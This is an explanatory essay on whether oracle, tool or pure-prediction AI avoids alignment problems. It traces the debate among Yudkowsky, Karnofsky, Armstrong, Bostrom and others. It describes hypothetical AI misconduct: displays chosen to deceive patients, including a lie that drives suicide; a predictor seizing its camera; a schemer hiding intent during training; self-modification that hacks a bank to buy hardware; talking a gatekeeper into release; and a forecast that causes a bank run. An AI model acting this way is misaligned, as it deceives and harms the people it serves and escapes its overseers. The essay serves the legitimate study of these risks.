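# Yudkowsky's "Dreams of Friendliness" and the case against oracle AI as a shortcut

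## What did "Dreams of Friendliness" argue about oracle AI?

An oracle AI is a very capable artificial intelligence that only answers questions, leaving people to decide what to do with the answers. A superintelligence, meaning a system far better than any human at almost every kind of thinking, could be used this way to supply cures and inventions while people kept control of what happened in the world. The idea was circulating by 2005, when members of SL4, a mailing list about superhuman AI, argued over an "Oracle-approach" in the thread *Re: Passive AI*.

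Eliezer Yudkowsky responded to the idea of an oracle AI in a blog post, *Dreams of Friendliness*, on 31 August 2008. He worked at the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and wrote for Overcoming Bias, a blog he shared with the economist Robin Hanson. He reported that every so often someone proposes "a superintelligence that answers human questions, instead of acting autonomously in the world". The usual reasoning is that such a system would need no goals and so could not have the wrong ones.

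Yudkowsky focused on the danger of an AI having the wrong goals. He used "Friendly AI" to mean both an AI whose goals fully cover what humans value and the problem of building one. In another post, *What I Think, If Not Why*, he described the aim as an AI that can rewrite itself a billion times in a row with a guarantee that its values stay the same. Those values could not be just a list of things its programmers happened to like.

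The dispute over oracle AI mixes three questions: whether a safe oracle is possible, whether it is easier to build than a safe AI that acts, and whether people would be content with it. "Dreams of Friendliness" mainly addresses the second. Yudkowsky argued that the builders of an oracle would still have to solve the Friendly AI problem.

### Smiles and boiling water

The post continues one from the day before, *Qualitative Strategies of Friendliness*, which criticizes a plan for a superintelligence that learns from human smiles. The plan was based on a 2001 proposal by Bill Hibbard, an AI researcher, to hard-wire the recognition of human happiness into superintelligent machines as their values. When Hibbard objected to criticism of his proposal, Yudkowsky (2006) replied in *Re: Two draft papers* that other researchers had made similar mistakes and that Hibbard had published his.

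The reasoning behind the plan is that happy people smile, smiles reinforce whatever the AI has just done, and so the AI will do more of what makes people happy. Yudkowsky compared this to qualitative reasoning, a term from cognitive science for working out whether one thing increases or decreases another without calculating by how much. A cook who turns up the burner to boil water faster is reasoning qualitatively, which works well in a kitchen partly because the cook can watch the pot.

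Yudkowsky expected a superintelligence built to make people happy to fail in three ways. If it measures happiness by smiles, the measure is unreliable because smiles have other causes, and a powerful enough system might manufacture microscopic smiling faces. If the designers make happiness itself the goal, they still have to define it, and a tiny program holding a large number in its "reward" register might qualify. Even a perfect definition would leave out the other things people care about. Yudkowsky imagined a parent who believes that a daughter is on her way to colonise a distant supercluster, when her ship has broken up. An AI with happiness as its only goal would never tell the parent.

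He added that many of these failures would stay hidden while the AI was weak, so early tests would look reassuring. A weak AI can get smiles only by pleasing people. It would gain other ways to get them later, when it was too strong to correct.

### Why an oracle would need goals

Yudkowsky argued that all this still applies to an oracle, even though nobody gives it a goal like happiness, because an AI needs goals "to decide how to think". A 100-character reply made of letters and spaces can take about 10¹⁴³ forms, and hardly any of them correctly answer a hard question. To find one that does, the system has to choose which evidence to gather and which methods to try and, in the scenario Yudkowsky had in mind, improve its own code until it becomes superintelligent. Each of these tasks means hitting a small target in a very large space of possibilities. He called a process that reliably hits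 such targets an optimization process, and the smaller the target, the more powerful the process. The Alignment Forum's reference page *Oracle AI* makes the same point about beliefs. An oracle could believe a great many things, few of them are correct, and whatever selects the correct ones is optimizing.

Yudkowsky used the example of telling the time to explain why people miss this. When someone asks you the time and you say "7:30", you want to answer, even though it doesn't feel as if you want anything. You also rely on a brain shaped by evolution, a watch you bought, and a skill of turning your head that you learned as a baby, but all of that stays in the background. People tend to predict other minds by consulting their own, which Yudkowsky called empathic inference, so they leave out of their picture of the AI whatever they fail to notice in themselves. Question-answering then looks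 like a separate part that an engineer could detach from the rest.

An oracle's goal of answering questions gives it subgoals, such as finding better methods, better code and more information. It also leads to the same failures as the smile plan. Yudkowsky's example is a naive oracle that fills the universe with tiny users who ask tiny questions, because those are quick and easy to answer.

This is hard to dispute as a claim about search but less secure as a claim about behavior, because a process can search hard for a true answer without steering anything outside the computer. Later critics made this objection.

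Yudkowsky wrote that an oracle would have to go through a billion self-modifications and still only answer questions at the end. If each modification independently carried a one-in-a-billion chance of corrupting the goal, the chance that the goal survived all of them would be only about 37 percent. A self-improving oracle therefore needs the same near-certain guarantee that its goal will survive as a self-improving agent, meaning an AI that chooses and carries out actions to bring about some outcome. This part of Yudkowsky's argument does not apply to an oracle that never modifies its own code, since it does not need that guarantee.

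### What a correct answer can leave out

People who propose an oracle usually picture one course of events, in which someone asks a question and gets a true, helpful answer. Yudkowsky thought that picturing a single outcome was harmless with kettles but dangerous with strong optimization processes, which have effects nobody planned. His example was natural selection, which favoured only replication but produced humans, who have drives of their own and have altered much of the Earth's land.

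A true answer can also do harm. A Friendly AI acting in the world would weigh the consequences of each plan by human values and reject the plans people would hate. An oracle whose only goal is correctness has no reason to do this. Asked for the cheapest way to make a fertiliser, it might correctly describe a process that also poisons the groundwater, because nobody asked about groundwater. The previous day's post illustrates this indifference with Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov. Deep Blue's moves kept changing the number of pieces on white squares minus the number on black squares, but that number played no part in how it chose them. An oracle without human values could be just as indifferent to clean water.

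Yudkowsky also distrusted the people who would use an oracle. He argued that politicians already control nuclear weapons they could not have invented, and that an oracle would give its users powers no human could have invented.

A reader challenged this part of the argument in the comments. If an oracle in one room and a team of scientists in another write identical answers to scientific questions on slips of paper, the reader asked, why call the oracle's room more dangerous? The reader added that when people misuse a discovery, they are responsible, not the test tubes. The reply was that scientists want to go on living, so a scientist who notices that a discovery could destroy the world may refuse to develop it and will probably mention the danger. An oracle's answers have not passed through that filter. The reader answered that people who use databases and search engines already know that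 results come without context, and take care when using them.

Both have a point, and much depends on how well people can check the answer. A careful chemist would probably catch the problem with the fertiliser. But if a machine works on principles no human understands, there may be nobody who can catch a comparable flaw in its design, and that is the kind of design people would want a superintelligence for.

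### Asking the oracle for a Friendly AI

Computer scientists call a problem AI-complete if solving it would take a general, human-level AI. Yudkowsky adapted the term, calling a problem FAI-complete if it is as hard as the whole Friendly AI problem. He wrote that building an oracle must be FAI-complete if the oracle can correctly answer the typed question "What is the code of an AI that always does the right thing?"

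The argument is what mathematicians call a reduction. If the oracle existed, someone could type in the question, run the program it printed, and have a Friendly AI. Anyone who can build the oracle can therefore build a Friendly AI with little extra work, so the oracle cannot be much easier to build. The original difficulty remains, because the program will be correct only if the oracle already works from what the questioner means by "right". Yudkowsky also asked why an oracle with that knowledge would need human questioners. If it knows which questions people should ask, its builders could let it act on that knowledge directly.

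This argument applies only to an oracle that can answer that particular question correctly, and many useful oracles could not. A pocket calculator is already a superhuman oracle in one narrow field. A system could prove theorems better than any mathematician and still be unable to answer questions about what is right. The reduction also fails for a fully general oracle if it is allowed to say that it does not know. Peter, a commenter on Yudkowsky's post, made a similar objection at the time, describing a range of possible systems from ordinary program-verification software to the oracle in the post. The simpler systems in that range could even help with parts of the Friendly AI problem.

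But the option of saying "I don't know" helps only if the oracle can tell that it has misunderstood the question. An oracle that is confident in a mistaken notion of "right" would print a program anyway.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom took a related but weaker position in *Superintelligence* (2014). He held that building an AI that can answer any question in ordinary language is AI-complete, and that anyone able to do so could probably also build an AI with a decent grasp of human intentions. His claim is only about understanding. A system can understand what people intend and still have a goal that takes no account of it, so an AI-complete oracle need not be FAI-complete.

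### A goal of having no effects

Yudkowsky's imagined opponent also proposes sealing the AI in a box so that it can affect the world only by talking. Yudkowsky replies that human beings are not secure systems, and points to his AI-box experiment, a role-play in which he played the confined AI and tried to talk a human gatekeeper into releasing it. The opponent then proposes building the restriction into the AI's goals. The AI would have a utility function, a rule that assigns each outcome a number for the AI to maximize, and any effect on the world outside the approved channel would score minus infinity.

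No physical computer can satisfy that rule. Computing moves electrons, and the gravity of a spinning hard drive shifts objects outside the room by distances on the scale of a neutron. When the opponent objects that nobody cares about a neutron's width, Yudkowsky answers that tiny disturbances grow into large ones in a chaotic system such as the weather. Every option therefore scores minus infinity, so the AI's utility function gives it no reason to choose one over another.

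Certainty is not required. Suppose an answer is worth 10 points, and the oracle can produce it by a careful method with a one-in-a-trillion chance of a side effect or a reckless method with a one-in-two chance. Each method's expected score is 10 minus the product of the penalty and the probability of a side effect.

| Rule | Careful method | Reckless method |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite penalty | −∞ | −∞ |
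| Penalty of 1,000,000 | 9.999999 | −499,990 |
| Penalty of 1,000,000, and any moved atom is a side effect | −999,990 | −999,990 |

Under the infinite penalty, the oracle cannot rank the careful method above the reckless one. With a finite penalty it can, but only if "side effect" means something narrower than any physical change. If every moved atom counts, both methods are certain to incur the penalty, so it has no effect on which one the oracle chooses.

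So the designers need to define side effects, and they can't rely on size. A hard drive's gravitational pull might determine whether a hurricane forms much later, and a dangerous new virus weighs almost nothing. The designers could drop the infinite number and tell the system to minimise the probability of side effects first, comparing answers only to break ties. This would rank careful behaviour above reckless behaviour, but the oracle would give up any amount of usefulness for the slightest reduction in risk, and the designers would still need to define side effects.

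Yudkowsky admitted that infinite negative utility was a silly version of the idea, but he had heard people propose it as if it simply added emphasis, as in an order to an employee. That version fails on the arithmetic. The difficulty of defining an effect is more general, and he traced it to how people see the world. They divide it into objects and noticeable events, so they imagine a machine's effects as separate rays that it could switch off. Nothing in physics corresponds to those rays. "A question from the programmers" and "the way the programmers meant it" are also human categories, and another mind might draw its boundaries elsewhere. For most of their history, humans did not know they were made of cells, and a superintelligence might sort the world by features that nobody has yet discovered.

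An earlier post, *Magical Categories*, illustrates how many possible boundaries there are. A black-and-white picture 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65536 possible pictures. The number of ways to sort those pictures into examples and non-examples of a concept is 2 raised to that number. No realistic set of labelled examples narrows this down to one. Which boundary the learner settles on depends almost entirely on its inductive bias, its built-in tendency to favor some boundaries over others. An AI might still settle on the right one, since children learn "question" and "promise" from a modest number of cases. But the designers of an oracle are relying on its inductive bias to resemble a human's, and they would need some reason to think it does.

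### The Friendly Oracle

Yudkowsky wrote that one could build an oracle, but that getting it to behave as its proposers imagine is a "big nontrivial Friendly AI problem". He ruled out solving this problem with everyday reasoning and empathy alone, without a technical account of what the system computes.

In the comments, a reader asked whether the first Friendly AI should be an oracle as a safety measure, or whether that would be like adding two bits of safety to the fifty that the theory already provided. If each bit halves the chance of disaster, two bits cut it to a quarter. Yudkowsky replied that Bostrom, one of the few people he did not disagree with lightly, thought the idea might be important, so every year or so he reconsidered how much safety it would add. But he wanted to call it a Friendly Oracle AI, because its builders would not be "skipping any of the theoretical work".

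Yudkowsky told Peter that in the best version, the builders would have guaranteed the oracle's self-improvement and taught it what "should" means, and the oracle would check the distant effects of its own answers and be able to refuse to give them. He then asked whether restricting such a system to answering questions would still add much safety. Another commenter suggested that it might, because a bug that would be catastrophic in a Friendly AI acting freely might not be catastrophic in an oracle, and the oracle could review the plans for the freer system and point the bug out. This is an argument for building in stages. It fits reasonably well with Yudkowsky's position, since the builders would need just as much theory and the oracle stage would only limit the damage if that theory contained a mistake.

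Bostrom's published view is slightly more favourable to oracles. He wrote *Thinking inside the box* (2012), a journal article on using and controlling an oracle AI, with Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous, and that even this narrow approach presents considerable challenges.

Two years later, in *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compared oracles with what he called genies, which carry out a command and then wait for the next, and sovereigns, which pursue long-range aims on their own. *From Superintelligence*, an unsigned set of notes on the book, lists the advantages of an oracle over the other two. It has less need to understand human intentions, since it does not have to work out how people would want a command carried out. Its builders can confine it to one field, such as mathematics,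 or to yes-or-no answers and probabilities. Even an oracle that nobody trusts can be useful when answers are hard to find but easy to check. For example, finding the factors of a very large number may take enormous computation, but anyone can check them by multiplying them together.

That last advantage does not depend on the oracle having good goals, so it is the most direct exception to Yudkowsky's case. But it applies only to some questions. Multiplying the factors confirms a factorisation, while no such quick test exists for a proposed economic policy or the long-term effects of a drug.

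According to the same notes, an oracle could give its operator enormous power, perhaps a decisive advantage over everyone else, with little protection against foolish use. A contributor to the SL4 thread had answered a similar worry in 2005 by arguing that whoever builds the first general AI will control something dangerous, whether or not it is an oracle, so the choice of questioner is not a special objection to oracles. In Katja Grace's summary of Bostrom's chapter for an online reading group, *Superintelligence 15* (2014), each type of system could more or less imitate the others, so they do not differ in what they can ultimately do, and it is less obvious than it seems which is safest. An oracle's safety depends heavily on the person asking the questions, a weakness that a sovereign with the right goals would not have.

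## Does a tool AI that only displays its plans avoid the problem?

Holden Karnofsky, co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in May 2012 that the debate about agents and oracles had missed a safer option, which he called a tool. His essay *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* explained on the forum LessWrong why GiveWell did not recommend donating to Yudkowsky's organisation. One of his three main objections was that the institute ignored the difference between agents and tools. He thought that switching on a Friendly AI and letting it reshape the world would have a more than 90% chance of ending in disaster, even if a hundred experts had checked its design. He wanted people to be able to use a powerful AI without taking that step.

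### Google Maps as a model

Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which considers several routes, scores each by distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it. He generalised this into two sets of instructions:

- **Tool:** calculate which action would maximise some quantity P, given a set of data D. Then summarise the calculation for the user, including what the action is, what it would probably lead to, and which other actions score well.
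- **Agent:** calculate which action would maximise P, given D. Then carry it out.

If the calculation is a separate part of the program, as Karnofsky believed it was in nearly all modern software, programmers can make the program either display the result or act on it. For example, IBM's Watson, which played the quiz show Jeopardy!, could have listed its candidate answers with their scores instead of speaking one of them.

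The tool only reports which action would make P high. It has no instruction to make P high itself. Karnofsky therefore called it a category error to say that such a program "wants" something, and he saw no reason for it to deceive anyone. It might misinterpret a question and rank the wrong action first, but it would not try to hide the mistake.

Karnofsky found the main argument of "Dreams of Friendliness" vague. Yudkowsky wrote that an AI needs goals to decide how to think, but did not explain why a powerful optimization process could not run as a tool, the way other software does. Karnofsky also doubted that self-improvement had to produce an agent. A tool could go through a set number of rounds of improvement and then stop, leaving its builders with a better tool.

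Others had told him that a tool would need to gather data to score its options well, and that gathering data is itself a way of acting in the world. He answered that the tool treats its data set D as fixed. If more data would help, the tool displays what it would collect and why, and people decide whether to collect it. Programmers might allow a few safe actions from the start, such as Google queries, and later stop reviewing the kinds of request that had caused no trouble.

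Karnofsky also distinguished tools from oracles. In the discussions he had seen, an oracle was either an unfriendly AI trapped in a box or an AI with a utility function that made it "wish" to answer helpfully. He thought the second kind would probably be as hard to design as a Friendly AI. Commenters replied that he had misread the term, which usually meant an AI with the goal of answering questions, and that the box was a separate precaution. They were probably right about the word, but this did not affect his proposal, because a tool is supposed to have no such goal.

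### The program and its missing parts

Karnofsky had already sketched the program in emails to Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who supported the institute's work. The published exchange, Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), includes a few lines of pseudocode, an outline in the style of a computer program. The steps are:

1. Turn the user's request into a scoring rule.
2. Take each possible action in turn and predict its outcome from the fixed data.
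3. Score that outcome, and keep the action if it beats the best one so far.
4. Report the winning action in a display like that of Google Maps, with predictions for different times and conditions.

Karnofsky thought that only the prediction step had to go beyond what people and computers could already do. He imagined this step as human-quality prediction running on better hardware. He agreed that the result would be "enormously dangerous", because it would help its users get whatever they wanted, but he expected the danger to come from greedy or malicious users. Tallinn worried that someone could easily turn the tool into an agent. A short "master" program could repeatedly query it for the data to send over the internet to achieve some goal, and then send that data.

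In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (June 2012), Yudkowsky accepted that a tool might turn out to be the best design, but he denied that its builders could do without Friendly AI research. He called four parts of the tool AI sketch "magical", meaning that nobody had said how they would work. The program has to understand what the user wants, model the world well enough to predict the results of actions, find a good plan without trying every possible one, and explain that plan to the user. An agent also needs the first three abilities, so Yudkowsky expected tools and agents to look much more alike inside than outside.

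The Rubik's Cube shows why the search matters. It is easy to work out exactly what any one sequence of moves does, but each move can be any of 18 turns, so there are about 10²⁵ sequences of 20 moves. A computer that tried a billion a second would need about 400 million years to try them all. By Yudkowsky's account, researchers took 15 years to prove that some positions need at least 20 moves, and another 15 to write a program that solves every position in 20 or fewer. They did it by studying the structure of the puzzle and inventing a better method than the one human brains use.

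A tool that planned better than people in medicine or engineering would likewise have to do original research and write its own programs. It would find an action that scores well on P among those its methods can reach, rather than the one that truly maximises P, so the result would depend on its methods as well as on P. The word "calculate" in Karnofsky's instructions covers all of this. A commenter added that a system that generates ideas and runs internal experiments seems both more useful and riskier than a chess program with a fixed search method.

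The Cube makes Google Maps weak evidence of how a tool that can invent new medicines would work internally, but it does not show that the tool's search would affect anything outside the computer.

### One medical question, three scoring rules

Explaining a plan is also harder than it looks. If a user asks Deep Blue why it recommends a move, the full answer is a tree of billions of positions. Yudkowsky argued that if a tool recommends a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, people cannot confirm for themselves that the protein will fold as predicted. His example leaves out that a laboratory could make the protein and test it, but many plans cannot be tested as cheaply and safely.

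The builders might therefore require the tool to choose explanations that people understand. The tool then needs a rule for choosing among possible displays. Suppose a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the standard treatment works four times in five.

If displays are scored by the accuracy of the patient's beliefs, an honest display leaves the patient 80 percent confident of a cure. On average, the patient will have assigned a probability of 0.68 to the actual outcome (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Viliam_Bur, a commenter on LessWrong, imagined a display that would score higher. It tells the patient that death is soon and unavoidable, with 99.999 percent reliability. The patient believes this and dies by suicide, which makes the prediction true and eliminates the disease without anyone paying for treatment.

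If the AI chooses its explanation by how good the outcome would be, it can end up choosing a lie. The patient might skip some doses after an honest explanation but take all of them after a false warning that one missed dose is fatal. If the warning raises the chance of a cure to nine in ten, the AI would display it instead of the honest explanation. The builders also have to define a good outcome, which is the problem they hoped to avoid by building a tool.

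Choosing the display that would make the patient happiest is no better. That display might persuade the patient to take a euphoric drug and stop worrying about the disease.

A rule that required both accuracy and a good outcome would exclude some of these answers. Its designers would still have to decide how much accuracy to give up for a better outcome, which depends on what people value. Karnofsky instead proposed that the tool not choose what to display based on the effects of displaying it. It would calculate the best treatment and then print the result by a fixed procedure. This removes the incentive behind all three failures, but the procedure still has to leave out most of the calculation.

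### What a summary can leave out

Stuart Armstrong, who wrote the 2012 article on oracles with Sandberg and Bostrom, thought summarising the plans was nearly the entire problem. His *Tools versus agents* (2012) explains that a disastrous plan to prevent human suffering would appear on the screen as a series of steps, such as running an algorithm, funding a laboratory and emailing a politician, rather than as "kill all humans". People would have to judge it by the tool's summary. If the designers forgot to make the summary cover human autonomy, a plan that destroyed autonomy could look as good as one that protected it.

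People could not fix this by comparing several summaries and choosing the best, because they would not know what the summaries were describing. They could train the tool on small problems whose answers they know, but Armstrong saw no guarantee that the training would carry over to plans affecting the whole future of humanity.

Yudkowsky gave a more everyday example in the comments on his reply, a plan that frees up a large amount of computer storage by overwriting everyone's music collection. A tool without the information that people value music may not list this as an effect. If it lists every changed file, nobody will finish reading the list. A person who asks what a plan will do wants to hear about the effects that matter to them, so the tool has to be able to identify those effects.

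None of these omissions requires the tool to want anything, so Karnofsky's reason for expecting it not to lie does not rule them out.

Armstrong concluded that a tool was only slightly safer than a free agent. The one real advantage he found was that if a plan killed people one by one, those following a tool's instructions would notice the first deaths and stop, whereas an agent could continue. But a plan that people abandon does not achieve its goal, so a tool that takes their reactions into account will favour plans they never want to stop, including seductive ones. A commenter objected that a tool could instead report which plan would give the highest P if carried out, without considering the effects of the report itself. Another commenter thought Karnofsky had in mind a more transparent and less powerful system than Armstrong's, with reasoning that engineers could inspect and debug.

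### AIXI and the Netflix Prize

Karnofsky tried to make the dispute more exact by using AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal agent. AIXI predicts its inputs with every possible program, giving shorter programs more weight (2⁻ⁿ for a program *n* bits long), and takes the actions with the highest expected reward. No real computer could run AIXI, so Karnofsky supposed that someone had found an efficient approximation.

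Karnofsky's version would calculate AIXI's best policy, print it in readable form and answer questions about its effects, all by fixed procedures with no utility function. It would contain no code to carry out the policy. People would examine the policy, adjust the program until the policy looked safe, and then carry it out by other means. After enough successes, they could automate more of the process. Karnofsky thought this kind of experiment would work better than trying to complete a theory of Friendliness before any powerful AI existed.

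In the comments on his reply, Yudkowsky answered that AIXI could not represent the goals Karnofsky wanted to give it. The programs inside it predict the next piece of sense data, a 0 or a 1. One might model the world as atoms and another as a grid of cells, and the designers would not know which parts of either stood for a patient. They could have AIXI maximise the number of healthy faces on a hospital camera, or anything else they can calculate from its inputs, but not the number of healthy patients. A recording of healthy faces would score as well as real ones. Yudkowsky said that this problem was unsolved even for a very simple simulated world and a program with unlimited computing power.

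He also doubted that a fixed procedure could turn AIXI's policy into advice. The policy is a set of raw outputs, and explaining it would probably mean working out which statements people would understand or misunderstand, and so again choosing statements for their effects.

Karnofsky replied that ordinary software developers had often overcome both difficulties. His example was Google Maps, which has limited inputs and calculates in a way he could not follow, yet makes good predictions about real roads and displays a map that helped him understand them. Yudkowsky thought Google Maps was too simple to settle the matter. He pointed to the winning entry in the Netflix Prize, a million-dollar contest to predict which films people would like. The entry blended 107 algorithms, and he thought it would be much harder to find out why it made a particular recommendation. Karnofsky guessed that its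 developers had good ways of finding out.

Yudkowsky admitted that AIXI's problems don't necessarily apply to every design. He called the rest of the disagreement "reference class tennis", in which each side picks the comparison that suits it. In his own approach, he planned to keep parts of a Friendly AI understandable to its programmers, but he expected this to account for perhaps 30 percent of the total difficulty and thought it might make the whole plan fail.

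Karnofsky asked for examples of software whose developers had needed to prove it safe before running it. One commenter suggested cryptographic libraries and space shuttle navigation. Another pointed out that an encryption scheme can fail despite a thoroughly checked proof, because the proof covers only an idealised machine and an attacker can work out the secret key from how long a real computer takes to run the scheme.

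### Checking an answer without trusting its author

If people could check a tool's answers, they would not have to understand how it reached them. Yudkowsky later denied that people could check the answers that matter most. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he discusses what he calls pivotal acts, which are powerful enough to stop anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. He claims that no AI output could both enable such an act and be "humanly checkable" beforehand. He reasons that if people cannot already carry out the act, the AI's plan must depend on something they do not know, so they cannot work out all its results.

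This conclusion needs a further assumption, because people can often check what they could not have found. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made this objection in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), writing that checking is much easier than generating in almost every field of practical research and development. He also rejected the idea that safety depends on a single decisive act, arguing that AI systems could reduce the danger through many smaller contributions, including research on alignment.

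The clearest examples of checking an AI's work without trusting the AI come from mathematics in 2026. Lean is a program that checks every step of a formal proof against the rules of logic. Hales (2026) recounts in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that formalising the proof of the Kepler conjecture took about 20 years of human work. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, for which its AI had written 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard described testing it in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog Xena. His own computer ran out of memory, so Anthropic gave him access to a machine with 96 processor cores. The code compiled there, and he did not have to trust the AI or read every line.

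In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman wrote that he believes results verified in Lean but regards this as basically an appeal to authority, since he has not convinced himself by studying them. But the authority is the checker, which applies the same rules whoever wrote the proof, and the user of an oracle would want that kind of trust.

People still have to check what the AI has proved. Buzzard gives a formal statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Of the 722 mathematics papers OpenAI released in October 2026, 290 had Lean code. Buzzard found that in about 38 of these, the code does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not said that it did. A correct formal proof may also differ from the written argument beside it. *Navier–Stokes Lost in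 Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) finds such a mismatch in OpenAI's proof about the equations of fluid flow.

These proofs show that an answer beyond human ability can be safe to accept. They do not refute Yudkowsky's narrower claim, because a plan for preventing a dangerous AI, unlike a theorem, would depend on how people and governments behave. Lean would not help the patient much either, because someone would still have to define "side effect" formally.

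### What changed Karnofsky's mind

By 2016 Karnofsky was working at the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation that had grown out of GiveWell, and he had come to regard advanced AI as a serious risk. His essay *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* gives several reasons, only some of which concern the argument about tools.

Karnofsky had learned more about deep learning, which trains large neural networks on data, and reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding its successes. Both seemed to make it extremely hard to see how a program reaches its results. Reinforcement learning also suggested that an effective agent might be much easier and faster to build than an effective tool. He had recognised both possibilities in 2012 but thought them unlikely. The loss of transparency damages his original proposal most, because a tool was supposed to let people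 inspect its reasoning before acting.

He called experts' reactions the most important factor. In 2012 few relevant experts endorsed the institute's views, and he took this as a sign that experts knew of a strong counterargument, probably the distinction between tools and agents. After moving to San Francisco in 2013, he met more people who worked on AI and got the impression that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in the subject and had no particular rebuttal. When Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, he saw no AI researcher use the tool argument against it, which made him doubt that the distinction mattered.

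That is weaker evidence than what Karnofsky learned about deep learning. The researchers' silence showed that he had misjudged why they ignored the institute, but they had not examined the tool proposal and found it wrong. He still thought the tool approach had some potential, but now saw a greater risk that it would prove infeasible.

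## Could a system that only predicts be safe without human values?

Karnofsky's tool ranks actions and recommends one. A pure predictor only estimates how likely things are, so people have to think of the actions and compare them. A commenter on *Dreams of Friendliness* named Shane proposed such a machine in 2008, and the proposal was the strongest objection in that discussion.

### "A really fancy version of GZIP"

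Shane's machine would take in data, update one enormous probability distribution, and halt. People would then look up what they wanted to know, such as the chance of one event given another. Another commenter, Vladimir, replied that assembling accurate beliefs is a goal like any other, so the machine would still have a reason to acquire more resources. Shane answered that nothing in the program would look for them, and he compared it to GZIP, a common file compression program. Compression depends on prediction because a compressor saves space by giving shorter codes to symbols predicted to be more likely. An ideal code spends −log₂ p bits on a symbol with predicted probability p, so a symbol with probability 1/2 takes one bit and a symbol with probability 1/1,024 takes ten.

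Yudkowsky doubted that a superintelligent predictor could be so simple. To describe its surroundings, it would have to infer arbitrary programs and run them. If someone asked what a typical unfriendly AI would do, the predictor might have to run one inside its model. The builders might have left a flaw in the barrier around that model, or the simulated AI might produce information that tempts or manipulates whoever reads the distribution. He also imagined the predictor searching through compression programs and finding one that predicts extremely well because it contains a self-improving AI. He was "extremely doubtful of the concept of a passively safe superintelligence".

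Shane conceded that running arbitrary code could be a problem, but he had in mind something closer to context tree weighting, a method that predicts the next symbol from the ones just before it, run with vast amounts of data and hardware. Yudkowsky asked whether it could infer Newton's laws and said that if it couldn't, it was far from being an oracle. Shane guessed that it could not, but said that other statistical methods might approximate the laws' effects and that a machine like his could still make money by predicting markets. He also agreed with Vladimir that the difference between GZIP and a system that treats the outside world as extra computing power might be small.

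Large language models have since gone far beyond context tree weighting. Developers first train these models to predict text, and the models can state and apply Newton's laws. This weakens the suggestion that a machine built for prediction must be too limited to matter. It also supports Yudkowsky's point that a good predictor has to model other minds, since text is full of people pursuing goals. Whether modelling such a mind gives the predictor goals of its own is a separate question.

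### Two meanings of "optimizer"

Much of the disagreement comes from an ambiguity that Joar Skalse (2019) described in *Two senses of "optimizer"*. The word can mean a program that solves a computational problem, such as finding the cheapest diet that contains enough of every nutrient, or something that pushes its surroundings toward a particular state, as people do. Two computers might be equally good at solving very large diet problems, even if one does nothing else and the other also tries to stop people from switching it off.

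Skalse thought that parts of "Dreams of Friendliness" conflate the two meanings. He found a clearer case in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, where software that plans its own search for a solution might begin by acquiring more computers and eliminating people who could interrupt it. He knew of no good argument that making a system's internal search more powerful would lead it to choose outputs for their effects on the outside world.

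Commenters suggested two ways a system built only to predict could come to act on the world. Training changes a system from the outside, so it might turn a program that only solves problems into one that acts on its surroundings. Or a program looking for faster ways to run might try a version of itself that makes its circuits emit radio waves, reaches a nearby router, hacks a bank account and buys more hardware, which would let it finish sooner. The discussion also produced a remedy for the second case: rank the versions by a fixed formula that estimates their speed instead of by timing them, so that buying hardware would not improve a version's rank.

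A LessWrong post, *Some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist* (2022), argues that such remedies may not be enough. A consequentialist here means a system that chooses its outputs for their effects. If designers reward a system for predicting what a camera will show, it could get a perfect score by seizing the camera and feeding it a blank image forever. Training on old recordings removes that opportunity, because the system cannot change them. But a general predictor already makes thousands of decisions a second about what to attend to and calculate, and training shapes them all to serve accuracy. If the system later became able to take over its computer, the post argues, it would naturally use that ability for accuracy too. The post presents this as a default assumption, not a necessary conclusion.

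A commenter objected that developers train predictors by gradient descent, which makes many small adjustments, each reducing the error on the training examples. A partly developed schemer would sometimes mistake training for real use and predict less accurately in order to influence the world, and the adjustments would then weaken whatever made it do so. The post's author replied that a schemer would behave like a harmless predictor while it was too weak to scheme, and would hide its intentions once it was strong enough. The commenter answered that training would also not penalise a system that predicted accurately in training and then displayed a picture of a paperclip whenever people used it, but nobody expects to get such a system.

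The commenter's reply exposes a gap in the post's argument. Many possible systems would do well in training, so Yudkowsky needs a reason to expect training to produce one that schemes. He offers an analogy between deciding what to calculate and deciding to seize a computer, but the analogy doesn't settle whether training would do so.

### A forecast that causes a bank run

If people read its forecasts, a predictor can influence events without escaping from its computer. A self-fulfilling prediction comes true partly because people hear it. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a newspaper's AI that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money.

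A bank run illustrates the incentive. Suppose that depositors stay calm if the published chance of a run is below 0.5, which makes the true chance 0.05, and panic otherwise, which makes it 0.98. Forecasts of 0.05 and 0.98 would then both be accurate.

Now suppose the designers reward the system with the log score, the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened. Developers use the same measure to train language models. When forecasts cannot affect events, an honest forecast has the best expected score. Here the two honest forecasts score differently, and a score closer to zero is better:

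| Published chance | True chance | Expected log score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 ln 0.05 + 0.95 ln 0.95 ≈ −0.199 |
| 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 ln 0.98 + 0.02 ln 0.02 ≈ −0.098 |

A system that chooses its report to maximise its score will predict a run on the bank, because the panic this causes makes the outcome more certain and so easier to predict, even though the collapse itself does not raise the score.

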